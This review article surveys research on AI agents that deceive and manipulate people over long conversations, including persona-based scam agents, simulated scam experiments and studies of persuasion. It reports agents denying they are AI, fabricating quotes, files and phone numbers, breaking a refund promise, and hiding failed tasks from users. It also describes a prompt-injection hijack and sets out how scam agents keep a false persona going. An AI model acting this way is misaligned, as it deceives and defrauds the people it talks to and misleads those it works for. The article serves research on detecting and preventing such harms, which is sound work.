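# Deception and manipulation by AI agents over long conversations

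## What it means for an agent to deceive over many turns

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that runs in a loop with a memory, a goal and tools such as a messaging account. It can take many steps without a person specifying each one, so it can hold a conversation for hours or weeks. During that time it can deceive or manipulate whoever it is talking to.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, staged a case of this. Their volunteers, 22 of whom finished the study, thought they were helping with research on how people form relationships online. For seven days each of them chatted on WhatsApp with two strangers. One stranger was, depending on the volunteer, a freelance software engineer from Mumbai or a social media consultant from Delhi, with hobbies, a family and a great deal of interest in the volunteer's life.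 On the seventh day this new friend suggested installing a productivity app. No such engineer or consultant existed. An agent had written the messages, under instructions to build trust and to deny being an AI if anyone asked. One volunteer did grow suspicious, asked whether he was using AI to write his answers, and accepted the reply that he was typing between work projects. (The second stranger was a real person with a similar request, and fewer volunteers went along with it.)

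A chatbot that answers one question could not have done this, because it never starts a conversation, cannot tell how much time has passed since the last message, and can process only so much of a long exchange at once. Gressel and colleagues therefore built software around the model. Each morning, a program assembled new instructions containing the invented life story, the aim, the day's agenda, summaries of the previous days and the last 20 messages. If the volunteer fell silent for long, another part of the program assessed whether a friendly check-in would be welcome and, if so, sent one. The aim is perhaps the most important addition. The operator (the person or organisation that deploys the agent) sets it, and the target (the person or other agent it talks to) may not know it exists.

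Length matters for other reasons too. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, argued that every turn (one message and the reply to it) gives a system new information about the person, which it can use to adjust its approach. A long exchange also lets the system shift someone's views in steps too small to notice. Their more practical worry was that no human reviews most of these conversations.

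### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

The same paper defines the terms that *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) later used in experiments with 10,101 people. The broadest term is influence. Persuasion is influence that a person could, at least in theory, resist, and it includes both honest argument and manipulation. Deception is a type of manipulation. Coercion is not a form of persuasion. The table applies each term to an agent that sells something.

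| Term | How it works on the target | In a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence | Mentioning that the price rises on Friday, when it does |
| Manipulation | Exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the target's decision-making | Making the buyer feel guilty for hesitating |
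| Deception | Deliberately causes a false belief | Inventing the Friday price rise |
| Coercion | Removes any real choice, for instance by a threat | Threatening to publish the buyer's private messages |

The invented deadline is easy to classify in its plain form. The buyer forms a false belief that helps the sale, but the buyer can still walk away, so it is deception and not coercion. Small changes make the example harder. Suppose the operator sets a real deadline every night and renews it every morning. Each time the agent writes that the offer ends at midnight, the sentence is true, but the buyer still ends up with a false belief about tomorrow's price. Or suppose the deadline is real and the agent brings it up in every message. Akbulut and colleagues count "false urgency" among the eight manipulative cues they look for, yet their definition is based on pressure from a limited timeframe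 and does not strictly require the timeframe to be false.

Other researchers distinguish deception from manipulation differently. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) classified emails between agents that ran simulated vending-machine businesses. They count "artificial urgency" as manipulation and keep a separate category for claims contradicted by the simulator's records or the email's own text. An invented deadline can therefore fall into either category, depending on whether there is a record to check it against. This is a reasonable way to measure, but it means that rates of "deception" from different studies are not directly comparable.

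It is difficult to judge whether a model deceives "deliberately", but the word separates lies from mistakes. A model that simply gets a date wrong also leaves its reader with a false belief, and nobody would call that a lie. El-Sayed and colleagues quote an account of manipulation as intentional and covert, but their own working definition drops both conditions, which avoids having to settle what software can intend. Their criteria are whether an output is likely to change someone's beliefs or behaviour, whether it does so by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and whether it is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Akbulut and colleagues put "deliberately" back in. Li and colleagues' compromise seems the most workable. They label an email by what it does, then have a second model read the sender's logged reasoning for signs of knowing misrepresentation. The log is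 imperfect evidence, since what a model writes in its reasoning need not match what drives its output, but together with the operator's instructions it gives an investigator some way to tell a lie from a mistake.

A single conversation can also contain both rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between them "is hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body. An agent that talks to someone for three weeks will very likely do both. It makes more sense to label particular moves than whole conversations, and then to ask how much the result depended on the manipulative ones.

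### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Manipulation can harm someone in two ways. The process itself does harm, whether or not it succeeds, because it bypasses the person's reasoning and so fails to respect their autonomy. The outcome may also do harm, if the person ends up poorer, sicker or otherwise worse off.

A bad outcome doesn't always follow from a bad process, or a good outcome from a good one. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine a system that uses honest arguments to persuade someone to eat a healthier diet, after which the person develops an eating disorder. The WhatsApp experiment is nearly the reverse. It deceived its volunteers, but the app was harmless, and the researchers told everyone the truth afterwards and let them have their data deleted. Yet one volunteer wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real".

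Philosophers usually hold that manipulation is a *pro tanto* wrong even when nothing bad results, meaning that it always counts against an act, though other considerations can outweigh it. The ethics board that approved the WhatsApp study reasoned similarly. It allowed the deception because the risks were no greater than those of everyday messaging and no honest version of the study was feasible.

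The distinction between process and outcome also determines what a safety test measures. Outcomes vary with the person. El-Sayed and colleagues note that advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. The process, however, is visible in the text. Akbulut and colleagues measure both. Their proxy for harm in the process is propensity, the share of a model's replies that contain manipulative cues. Their proxy for harm in the outcome is efficacy, how far people's beliefs and behaviour change. Efficacy did not reliably rise and fall with propensity. In a long scam, the process goes on for weeks before there is any loss to measure.

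### Three routes to deception

An agent can deceive because its operator told it to, because deceiving serves a lawful goal, or because an outsider has taken control of it.

Directed deception is the simplest to describe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports on a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human, and filled them with personas run by Claude, Anthropic's model. The studio instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. It hired real people for the calls. According to Anthropic, the instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companionship product, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how it made money.

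An agent told to run a business profitably may deceive others without being instructed to. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models run simulated vending-machine businesses for a year and scores them on profit. In one test, Claude Opus 5 made up competitors' quotes when it negotiated with suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Li and colleagues studied 20 runs of the competitive version, in which the agents were told to run the business profitably. They found nothing for or against deception or collusion in the archived instructions they could read.

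An earlier run also shows why the number of turns matters. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a simulated customer for an expired chocolate bar, then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". Nothing in the message shows that the promise was false when the agent made it. Readers need the later turns and the reasoning between them to tell whether the agent lied because it already planned not to pay, or changed its mind later and broke its promise.

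An agent may also deceive its own user. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested agents built on 11 models. When something in their environment blocked a task, the agents typically hid the failure by guessing results or fabricating files.

A hijacked agent has an honest operator and a legitimate task, but is misdirected by text it reads while working. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. In a hypothetical case, a travel company's booking agent reads a doctored hotel page and then tells customers, in the same helpful tone as before, to send their deposits to a thief's account. Anthropic lists prompt injection of deployed AI software among current forms of opportunistic attack, but there is much less public evidence of hijacked agents going on to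 deceive people at length than there is for the other two routes.

The remedies differ because different people are in a position to fix the problem. In directed deception the operator is the wrongdoer, so advice to operators is useless. The model's maker can train it to refuse or can close the account, as Anthropic did with the dating studio. App stores, payment firms and the police can act too. But the maker can't stop an operator who runs an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's parameters and use them without the maker's supervision.

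When an agent deceives unprompted, its operator may well want it to be honest. Testing before deployment, a less single-minded goal and a way for the agent to pass awkward cases to a person are all worth trying. Telling the agent not to deceive may not be enough, since Guo and colleagues got only limited reductions from changing the prompt. What training rewards also matters. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which found strategic deception in bargaining agents, warns of the risk when developers train and deploy agents to maximise financial gain.

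A hijacked agent is mainly a security problem. Its operator can limit which outside text the agent reads and what that text can cause it to do, for instance by requiring a second check before any payment details change. Training a model to be honest would help less, because the agent may have good reason to believe the thief's account number is correct when it passes it on.

The routes can overlap. In one experimental condition, Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a hidden goal of pushing people towards one side of a choice, but told it not to deceive them or invent misinformation. The model still produced some manipulative cues. The operator in that case had created a situation in which manipulation was useful, without ordering it. Many commercial deployments are probably closer to this than to a scam or an innocent accident.

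### Contact, trust and extraction

Long scams, the best-documented form of directed deception, tend to follow the same course. In the contact stage, the scammer approaches many people to see who answers. In the trust stage, the scammer builds a relationship, and in the extraction stage, the scammer takes money or information. Gressel and colleagues call these stages hook, line and sinker. OpenAI calls them ping, zing and sting, and its *Scam operations* (2025) defines the sting as extracting money or valuable information.

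The middle stages of the two schemes, the zing and the line, do not quite match. A zing is anything that stirs up strong emotion, such as attraction, excitement about a deal or alarm over an unpaid bill, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that it sometimes arrives in the same message as the ping. A line takes weeks or months. OpenAI's scheme therefore also fits a scam that is over in an afternoon, whereas the scheme of Gressel and colleagues describes only slow scams, where an agent's memory and patience matter most. Their experiment covered the trust stage and a harmless stand-in for extraction. It could not test the contact stage, because the researchers had assigned the volunteers their partners and asked them to chat for at least 15 minutes a day.

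The stages overlap. OpenAI describes a fake Indonesian dating service whose advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Targets then moved to Telegram, where a "mentor" pressed them to complete a series of tasks, each with a larger payment than the last. OpenAI counts those payments as part of the "zing" and only the final demand, which the scammers called "the kill", as the "sting". Trust-building can also continue during extraction. In the investment scams that Gressel and colleagues investigated, victims often withdraw small amounts of real money early on, before the scammers press them for larger sums.

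The people talking to the victim often change, too, once trust is built. Former workers and managers told Gressel and colleagues that low-level workers handle the first two stages, then pass the victim to senior specialists who take the money. An agent that replaced only the low-level workers would never have to ask anyone for money.

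## How an agent keeps a deception going

To maintain a false identity for weeks, an agent has to keep track of its aim, its invented life and everything it has already told the target, and it has to choose when to write. The software around the model handles most of this.

*ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025) describes software of this kind for scam phone calls. A central program takes in what the target just said, looks up the conversation history and the plan, and prompts a language model for the next line. It then checks that line, can pass it to a speech generator, and repeats the process when the target replies.

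*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes almost the reverse, an agent called Chatterbox that poses as a trusting stranger so that researchers can study the scammers who approach it. Chatterbox has most of the same parts, and it was used with real people. In seven weeks it talked to 568 scammer accounts, in one case for 46 days, and its builders recorded what went wrong. Staff approved the early replies in every conversation and checked in regularly after that, so Chatterbox is better evidence of what each part does than of how far an agent can get alone.

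### Goal and plan

The planner turns the operator's aim, such as getting someone's bank details, into smaller steps. For a fake lottery win, ScamAgent's steps were to announce the prize, make it look official, ask the target to verify personal information and ask for a processing fee. After each reply, the program picks the next step. If the target objects, or the model refuses to write a line, the program can go back and try another approach.

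A plan can fail because the agent skips a step or never moves on to the next one. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran thousands of simulated scams, each limited to ten turns. When Llama 3.1 405B played the scammer in English, 75% of the conversations ended unresolved.

A short scam can work without a planner. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, gave ten current models only written instructions to play a marketplace seller who offers free patio furniture but wants a delivery fee in advance. When the simulated buyer paid, the median conversation was over by the third turn. Some models abandoned the scam's aim, however. Claude Opus 5.5 played the seller in 113 of its 120 conversations, but in 88 of those it let the buyer wait until delivery to pay, which defeats the scam.

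### Persona

The persona starts as a fact sheet. Each of Chatterbox's 37 characters had a name, an age, a home city, a job, a family, finances and favourite films, plus selfies showing the same invented face. Separate rules covered how the character behaved, such as how quickly to confide in someone and how much to write. The model receives all of this before every reply, so its answers stay consistent as long as the sheet covers the question.

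When the character sheet doesn't cover something, the model makes up a fact, which has to be saved to memory or the agent may contradict it a week later. Models also break character. Chatterbox's models sometimes wrote the other person's lines too, or ended a message with a comment on whether it was appropriate. In a sample call that Badhe printed, the target gives his name as John Doe, and the agent thanks him as "Ms." followed by a different name.

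A consistent persona can still be flat. In *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, a 2026 study of fraud training for older adults, one participant said the simulated fraudster "lacks the warmth that a real person has".

### Memory of earlier turns

An agent's memory stores both sides of the conversation and retrieves the parts relevant to the next message. ScamAgent stores the target's answers, its own earlier moves and its intermediate goals. Daily summaries, like those in the WhatsApp experiment, let an agent avoid rereading the whole conversation, but it loses any details they omit.

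Chatterbox had to keep a conversation's history across apps, because scammers often asked to move from a social network to WhatsApp. The history also had to include photos and voice notes, which other software turned into text for the model. That software described only the first frame of each video, so the model received nothing about the rest.

The researchers ran many personas at once but had only eight WhatsApp accounts, so personas with the same first name shared an account. If a scammer was already talking to one Alex on WhatsApp and invited a second Alex to move there, the system stopped the second conversation because both would have written from the same account.

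### Reading the reply and choosing the next move

ScamAgent uses the target's latest message, the conversation history and its plan to write its next message and set the tone. If the target seems confused or resistant, the agent can soften or harden its tone, change strategy or refer back to something it said earlier.

In one of Squire's conversations, Meta's Muse model, playing the seller, abruptly warned the buyer not to send money before receiving the furniture. In its next message, the seller attributed the warning to "the previous assistant" and went back to asking for half the fee. The buyer, played by the same model, had meanwhile dismissed the warning as a prompt injection and paid.

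### Timing and re-contact

The software has to give the model the time, the target's time zone and the length of any silence. The agent uses these to decide whether to answer now, wait, apologise for a delay or write first. In early trials, Chatterbox wished people good morning in the evening, discussed weekend plans midweek and ignored gaps of several days. Its builders then added the persona's local time to every message and gave each persona working hours, mealtimes and a bedtime.

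Replying too quickly can also expose an agent. Someone who answers within seconds at any hour doesn't seem to have a job and a family, so Chatterbox delayed its replies by a random interval.

Chatterbox never wrote first after a silence, unlike the agent in the WhatsApp experiment. Its researchers had decided for ethical reasons that a conversation should stop if the other person stopped replying. One scammer, however, wrote "I'm very worried about you" when Chatterbox failed to confirm that it had installed a trading app.

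### Voice, pictures and payment

An agent can use tools to produce more than text. ScamAgent, for example, can send each line to a commercial speech generator and adjust how urgent or sympathetic the voice sounds. Badhe ran all the experiments in text, though, so they don't show whether the voice helps or whether the agent could keep up with a live call.

Pictures matter because people ask for them as proof. Scammers requested a selfie in about a fifth of Chatterbox's conversations, and the agent sometimes tried to send one on a platform where it couldn't. The models' built-in tool calling was also unreliable and occasionally triggered actions that the researchers had disabled. The researchers replaced it with simple rules that detected requests for a photo or a change of app, and had a person confirm each request.

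To get paid, the agent needs somewhere the target can send money. Squire wrote fictional account names into the seller's instructions, and no money moved. A working scam would also need a real listing, an account that the marketplace doesn't delete and a way to move the money, none of which the experiment tested.

### What many turns add

Over several turns, an agent can learn about the person it is talking to, which it can't do when it sends a stranger a single message. One scammer asked a Chatterbox persona about its sleep, learned that it tried to be in bed by 23:00, and replied that he went to bed around 23:30. Later he asked what was in its cryptocurrency account and which phone it had. The questions about sleep and money look much alike in the transcript, and an agent with a memory can use the answers to both.

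Over several turns, an agent can also make a small request before a large one. Squire's "cautious" buyer disliked paying in advance, but still did so in 92% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam, almost always after the seller offered to take half now and half on delivery. Because the furniture doesn't exist, the seller profits even if the buyer pays only the first half. In longer scams, the small request often involves no money, only moving to another app or looking at a website.

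An agent can also repair a deception when the other person becomes suspicious, because people in a conversation often explain what is bothering them. A scam email gets no such feedback if a suspicious reader deletes it. Squire's "guarded" buyer said that sending half the money to a stranger was still sending money to a stranger, and wanted a phone number, a full name or some other way to find the seller again. The seller's instructions included no such details. Kimi K3 made up a phone number in 16 of these conversations and received the money in all 16. DeepSeek's model did the same in eight and also received the money every time. The buyers could not call the number because the chat was their only channel.

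A long conversation lets the agent split up a request that would look alarming as a whole. Each step can seem ordinary to the target, because real call centres also confirm names, mention deadlines and ask for account numbers. Badhe found that models also refused far less often when a scam reached them in pieces than when one prompt asked for all of it.

### How often simulated scams succeed

Badhe tested ScamAgent on five kinds of scam with three models that were no longer new in 2025. The targets were simple programs scripted to respond compliantly, sceptically or cautiously. A run counted as a full success if the agent completed all four of its planned steps without a refusal or a breakdown.

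| Type of scam | GPT-4 | Claude 3.7 | LLaMA3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical insurance | 59% | 50% | 71% |
| Prize or lottery | 61% | 52% | 70% |
| Posing as an authority | 54% | 43% | 62% |
| Fake job application | 64% | 49% | 74% |
| Government benefit | 64% | 49% | 68% |
| Average | 60% | 49% | 69% |

These figures are approximate at best. Badhe reports 20 runs for each combination of scam and model, so every percentage should be a multiple of 5, but most are not. The ranking may also have little to do with skill at deception. Claude 3.7 came last partly because 35% of its runs ended early, compared with 20% for LLaMA3-70B, and early endings included safety refusals.

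Yuan and colleagues paired eight language models in every combination of scammer and target, across ten types of fraud, and collected 18,648 conversations in Chinese and English. Two people checked the outcome of each conversation.

| Outcome | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| The scam succeeded | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| The target identified the scam | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| Nothing was settled in ten turns | 29.6% | 41.3% |
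| The conversation broke down | about 28% | about 21% |

Most breakdowns came from a model's safety rules, after fewer than three turns on average. The researchers had already left out OpenAI's GPT models, which refused at the first turn, so the table covers only models that would start.

Among those models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most successful scammer in English, at 14.5%, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most successful in Chinese, at 10.1%. Qwen-Max succeeded in less than 0.5% of its attempts in either language. It was also the easiest target in English, falling for 16.5% of the scams, while Claude fell for 1.5%. A successful scammer could also be identified often. Targets identified Claude's Chinese scams 66% of the time, well above the average, perhaps because Claude carried its scams through to an outcome while weaker scammers stalled.

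The simulated scammers used fairly uniform tactics. They tried to move the target to a private channel in more than 80% of conversations in both languages, and made up credentials or official-looking procedures nearly as often. They created urgency in 78% of English conversations and 51% of Chinese ones. Targets mostly responded by slowing the conversation down, insisting on official channels, questioning credentials and asking for time. These percentages are coarse because the researchers gave each conversation a single topic and then matched that topic to several tactics.

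Squire's experiment, published in November 2026, is the newest of these tests of whole conversations. Ten models each played the seller against four kinds of buyer, from credulous to guarded, in a total of 1,200 conversations. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of them, or 61%. Grok 4.7 refused every time. The buyer paid Kimi K3 in 93% of its conversations.

Unlike a count of payments, the logged reasoning can show whether a seller suspected a scam. In 472 conversations, the seller identified the arrangement as a possible scam in its reasoning or messages, and in 133 of those it took the money anyway. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5.5 told itself "I do intend to deliver", though there was nothing to deliver. Squire notes that in such reasoning the seller judged its own honesty and overlooked the buyer's risk. Some sellers never refused but quietly agreed to payment on delivery, which a count of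 refusals would also have missed.

Success rates of roughly 60%, 5% and 61% can't all measure the same thing, and they probably differ more because of the targets than because of the scammers. Yuan and colleagues told their targets to behave like ordinary customers but to give out no real sensitive information. Squire's buyers wanted the furniture, and their instructions set out what would persuade them to pay, so a seller who met those conditions would be expected to succeed. Since the same model played both parts, a low rate might also reflect a wary buyer rather than a scrupulous seller.

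### What a simulated target can and cannot show

Simulated targets let researchers run thousands of scams without hurting anyone. These tests can show whether a model will play the scammer, where its conversations break down and which lies it makes up unprompted, but not how many real people would fall for the scams.

Simulated people seldom leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared language models playing customers with 2,790 real sales conversations. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time and the real ones 45%. The scam simulations have a similar gap. Yuan and colleagues looked for targets who recognised that they could end the conversation at any point, and found them in none of the Chinese conversations and under 2% of the English ones. Real people would presumably have ended many of those ten-turn stalemates by blocking the scammer's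 number. Squire's guarded buyers did walk away 74 times, but they had been instructed to let the matter drop if the seller offered only pressure or reassurance.

Simulated people are also too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models in the role of the customer, using customer-service tasks that researchers normally give to simulated users. The models volunteered all their information at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. More capable models did not reliably behave more like people.

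The error does not always run in that direction, so a simulated success rate does not give even an upper limit. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Both studies concern customer service, and nobody has shown that the errors are the same size in fraud, but there is little reason to expect fraud to be easier to simulate.

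A simulated target can overlook a lot of odd behavior from a scammer. In one conversation that Yuan and colleagues present as a successful scam, Grok 4 plays the scammer, an investment adviser who keeps greeting the target as if for the first time and at one point introduces himself again. The target, played by Llama 3.1, still agrees to make a deposit.

The simulated conversations are also short. Yuan and colleagues stopped at ten turns and Squire at twelve. In Chatterbox's conversations with real scammers, cryptocurrency addresses and payment accounts typically first appeared after 70 or more messages, if they appeared at all. Short simulations hardly test memory or timing, and they may also distort which tactics appear. Spokoyny and colleagues found scarcity or urgency in only 6.7% of their real conversations and attempts to be liked in 95.7%. In the simulated scams, urgency was common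 and rapport-building appeared in only 17% to 20%. Part of this difference comes from the choice of scams, since Chatterbox looked for slow ones and most of the simulated scams were quicker types.

Badhe had five people read and rate 50 ScamAgent transcripts and 50 transcripts of real scam calls on a five-point scale. ScamAgent averaged 3.4 for plausibility and 3.6 for persuasiveness, while the real calls averaged 3.6 and 3.9. The raters knew they were judging transcripts and had nothing to lose.

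## How well it works on people

Gressel and colleagues' WhatsApp experiment is the closest anyone has come to measuring a long scam on people who didn't know they were talking to an agent. On the seventh day, 46% of the 22 volunteers (about ten people) installed the app the agent recommended, and 18% (about four) installed the one the human stranger recommended.

### A week with an agent and a human

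Every volunteer talked to both the agent and a human partner during the same week, so the comparison doesn't depend on one group of volunteers being more trusting than another. Gressel and colleagues gave the agent and the human partners similar invented life stories and the same seven-day agenda, which was based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats. The human partners came from the lead author's university and had six hours of training. Volunteers were paired with partners of the opposite gender, but the conversations stayed platonic.

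Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's side of the conversation, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the daily summaries. To make the replies look less polished, another program then split long ones into several messages, dropped some punctuation, added small typos and waited before sending. The agent had instructions to write messages of 10 to 30 words, and the software took it offline overnight.

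At the end of the week, the volunteers rated both partners on standard trust questionnaires. The agent scored higher on emotional trust (p = 0.004), felt connection (p = 0.020) and overall trust (p = 0.007). It also scored higher on reliability and on a scale designed for online communication, but chance could more easily explain those differences (p = 0.076 and 0.085).

Volunteers typically sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent. One called it "a very good listener" and another said its company was "almost addictive". They may have written to it more because they liked it, or they may have come to like it because it was always ready to talk. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but a scammer would benefit in either case.

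The agent also made obvious mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name and introducing itself a second time, but volunteers accepted excuses like "Sorry, I am so forgetful today". In a separate test, the researchers gave the agent's instructions to three models and asked each of them, in five different ways, whether it was an AI. None admitted it in any of the 300 attempts.

After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because people reinterpret oddities once they know the answer. The clues may also have been fairly easy to spot for anyone with a reason to look. In that case, a warning at the start of the week might have protected many volunteers, but the experiment didn't include one.

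The result for the app is weaker than the result for trust. Because the same people received both requests, its statistical significance depends on how many agreed to both. A standard test gives p = 0.03 if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the agent's, and p = 0.07 if only three did. The agent and the human also used different pretexts and recommended different apps, and some volunteers may have had more use for the agent's productivity app than for the human's puzzle game.

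Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, which the researchers attribute to lack of time or interest. People who found their new friends dull or slightly strange may have been most likely to lose interest, which would leave a more trusting group. Most of the volunteers had university degrees. Gressel and colleagues argue that such people are harder to fool than typical victims, but volunteers in a university study also have good reason to assume the strangers they meet in it are safe.

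The human partners were also a weak comparison because they lacked a scammer's months of practice, and the researchers expect that real scammers would have done better. Installing a harmless app is free, so we can infer little from the 46% about how many people would have sent money. Both models are also now well out of date. The experiment shows that an agent built in early 2025 could hold a stranger's trust for a week, and that it probably did so better than a briefly trained person.

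### Ten thousand shorter conversations

Akbulut and colleagues tested far more people for far less time. They ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in all, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About two-thirds then chatted with the model for at least five turns, while the rest turned over cards with one-sided arguments. The model always had a hidden goal of pushing people towards one option, and in about half of the conversations it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had two chances to act on it.

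In the policy studies, participants considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could ask to see an adviser and stake a $1 bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, one more powerful and one with fewer side effects, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

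The researchers report the results as odds ratios. In finance, among people who talked to the model given manipulative instructions, 316 moved at least half the distance from their starting position to full commitment to the fund they already preferred, and 328 did not, for odds of 0.96. Among people who read the cards, 99 did and 489 did not, for odds of 0.20. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.76. A ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards. An asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

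| Outcome | Model's instructions | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view grew stronger | Manipulate | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| | Hidden goal only | 1.39* | 3.53* | 0.73* |
| Switched sides | Manipulate | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
| | Hidden goal only | 1.83* | 3.05* | 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | Manipulate | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| | Hidden goal only | 1.25* | 1.16 | 1.05 |
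| Gave up or staked bonus money | Manipulate | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |
| | Hidden goal only | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.02 |

The model changed what people said more than what they did. In finance, 62% of those who talked to the manipulative version staked their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In public policy, 15% donated, compared with 12%, a difference that could be due to chance. In health, the version with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

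In the raw numbers, the manipulative version of the model did at least as well in health as in finance, but the cards it was compared with were also much more persuasive there. Conversations with it strengthened the preferences of 59% of participants in the health studies and 49% in finance, while reading the cards did so for 58% and 17%. The health cards were written as reviews by other users, which people may find more convincing than an analyst's opinion, and Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also suggest that safety training made the model duller on health, since participants rated it as less knowledgeable and more repetitive there.

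The human studies had no honest chatbot for comparison. Some of the model's advantage over the cards may have come from answering questions and giving good arguments, which can persuade people without manipulation. The odds ratios therefore measure the overall influence of a model with an agenda, not just the effect of manipulation.

To measure how often the model used manipulative tactics, the researchers had another model check the policy conversations for eight of them. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the first model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. But the researchers detected no difference between the two conditions in any of the four policy outcomes.

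Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to shift in the direction the model was pushing when it appealed to fear or guilt. They tended to shift more when it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may, for instance, have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. The counts are also approximate, because the judging model was right 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones.

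The manipulative version did better than the other at strengthening people's views in both finance and health, and in health it also did better at changing them. The researchers didn't count tactics in those conversations, so nobody can say which ones helped.

Results from one country were a poor guide to results in another. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit money, even though their existing views strengthened less.

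### Whether more conversation means more influence

Neither experiment shows what effect the length of the conversation had. Gressel and colleagues waited a week before making the request to any volunteer, and had no comparison group that received it on the first day, so their study can't rule out that ten people would have installed the app after an hour of pleasant conversation.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to testing this. They built a general-purpose chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version,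 and one of those groups finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

A single open conversation moved opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks of quiet persuasion did (0.36 standard deviations versus 0.034). The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the policy, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the quiet persuasion by one, which is within the range of chance.

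One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to make its argument. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of the group never encountered the argument. When the chatbot did make it, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

More exposure didn't shift opinions further. Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would get to persuade them. The third of users with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions didn't shift any more than the other group's. The effect didn't build up across weekly surveys either. Users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and were less willing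 to recommend it or keep using it.

This is evidence against one of El-Sayed and colleagues' fears, that an assistant could shift someone's views over a long period in steps too small to notice. It is less informative about scams, because Velez and colleagues deliberately restricted their chatbot to at most one mention per relevant session, and it never asked for anything. A scammer's agent spends weeks building a relationship and then makes an open request. The two results are compatible if people respond far more to a direct appeal than to hints, but a study would need to vary the length of the relationship before the request to measure how much it matters.

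Within a single conversation, the amount of information seems to matter more than the number of turns. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. Across 18,978 conversations, most of them about political issues, the models were more persuasive than every group. They moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did.

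The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length. It normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, but now it had to take a minute and a half to write about 55. Under these limits, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Its conversations had almost exactly as many turns as before, but contained about 12 factual claims instead of 37.

An agent pretending to be human can't take advantage of its ability to send a lot of information quickly, because a new friend who sends 300 words in a second is obviously a machine. The WhatsApp agent wrote short messages after a delay, so the volume of information probably doesn't explain why it was more successful than its human rivals. Its attentiveness and constant availability are more likely explanations. An agent that openly sells something as an AI can send long messages immediately.

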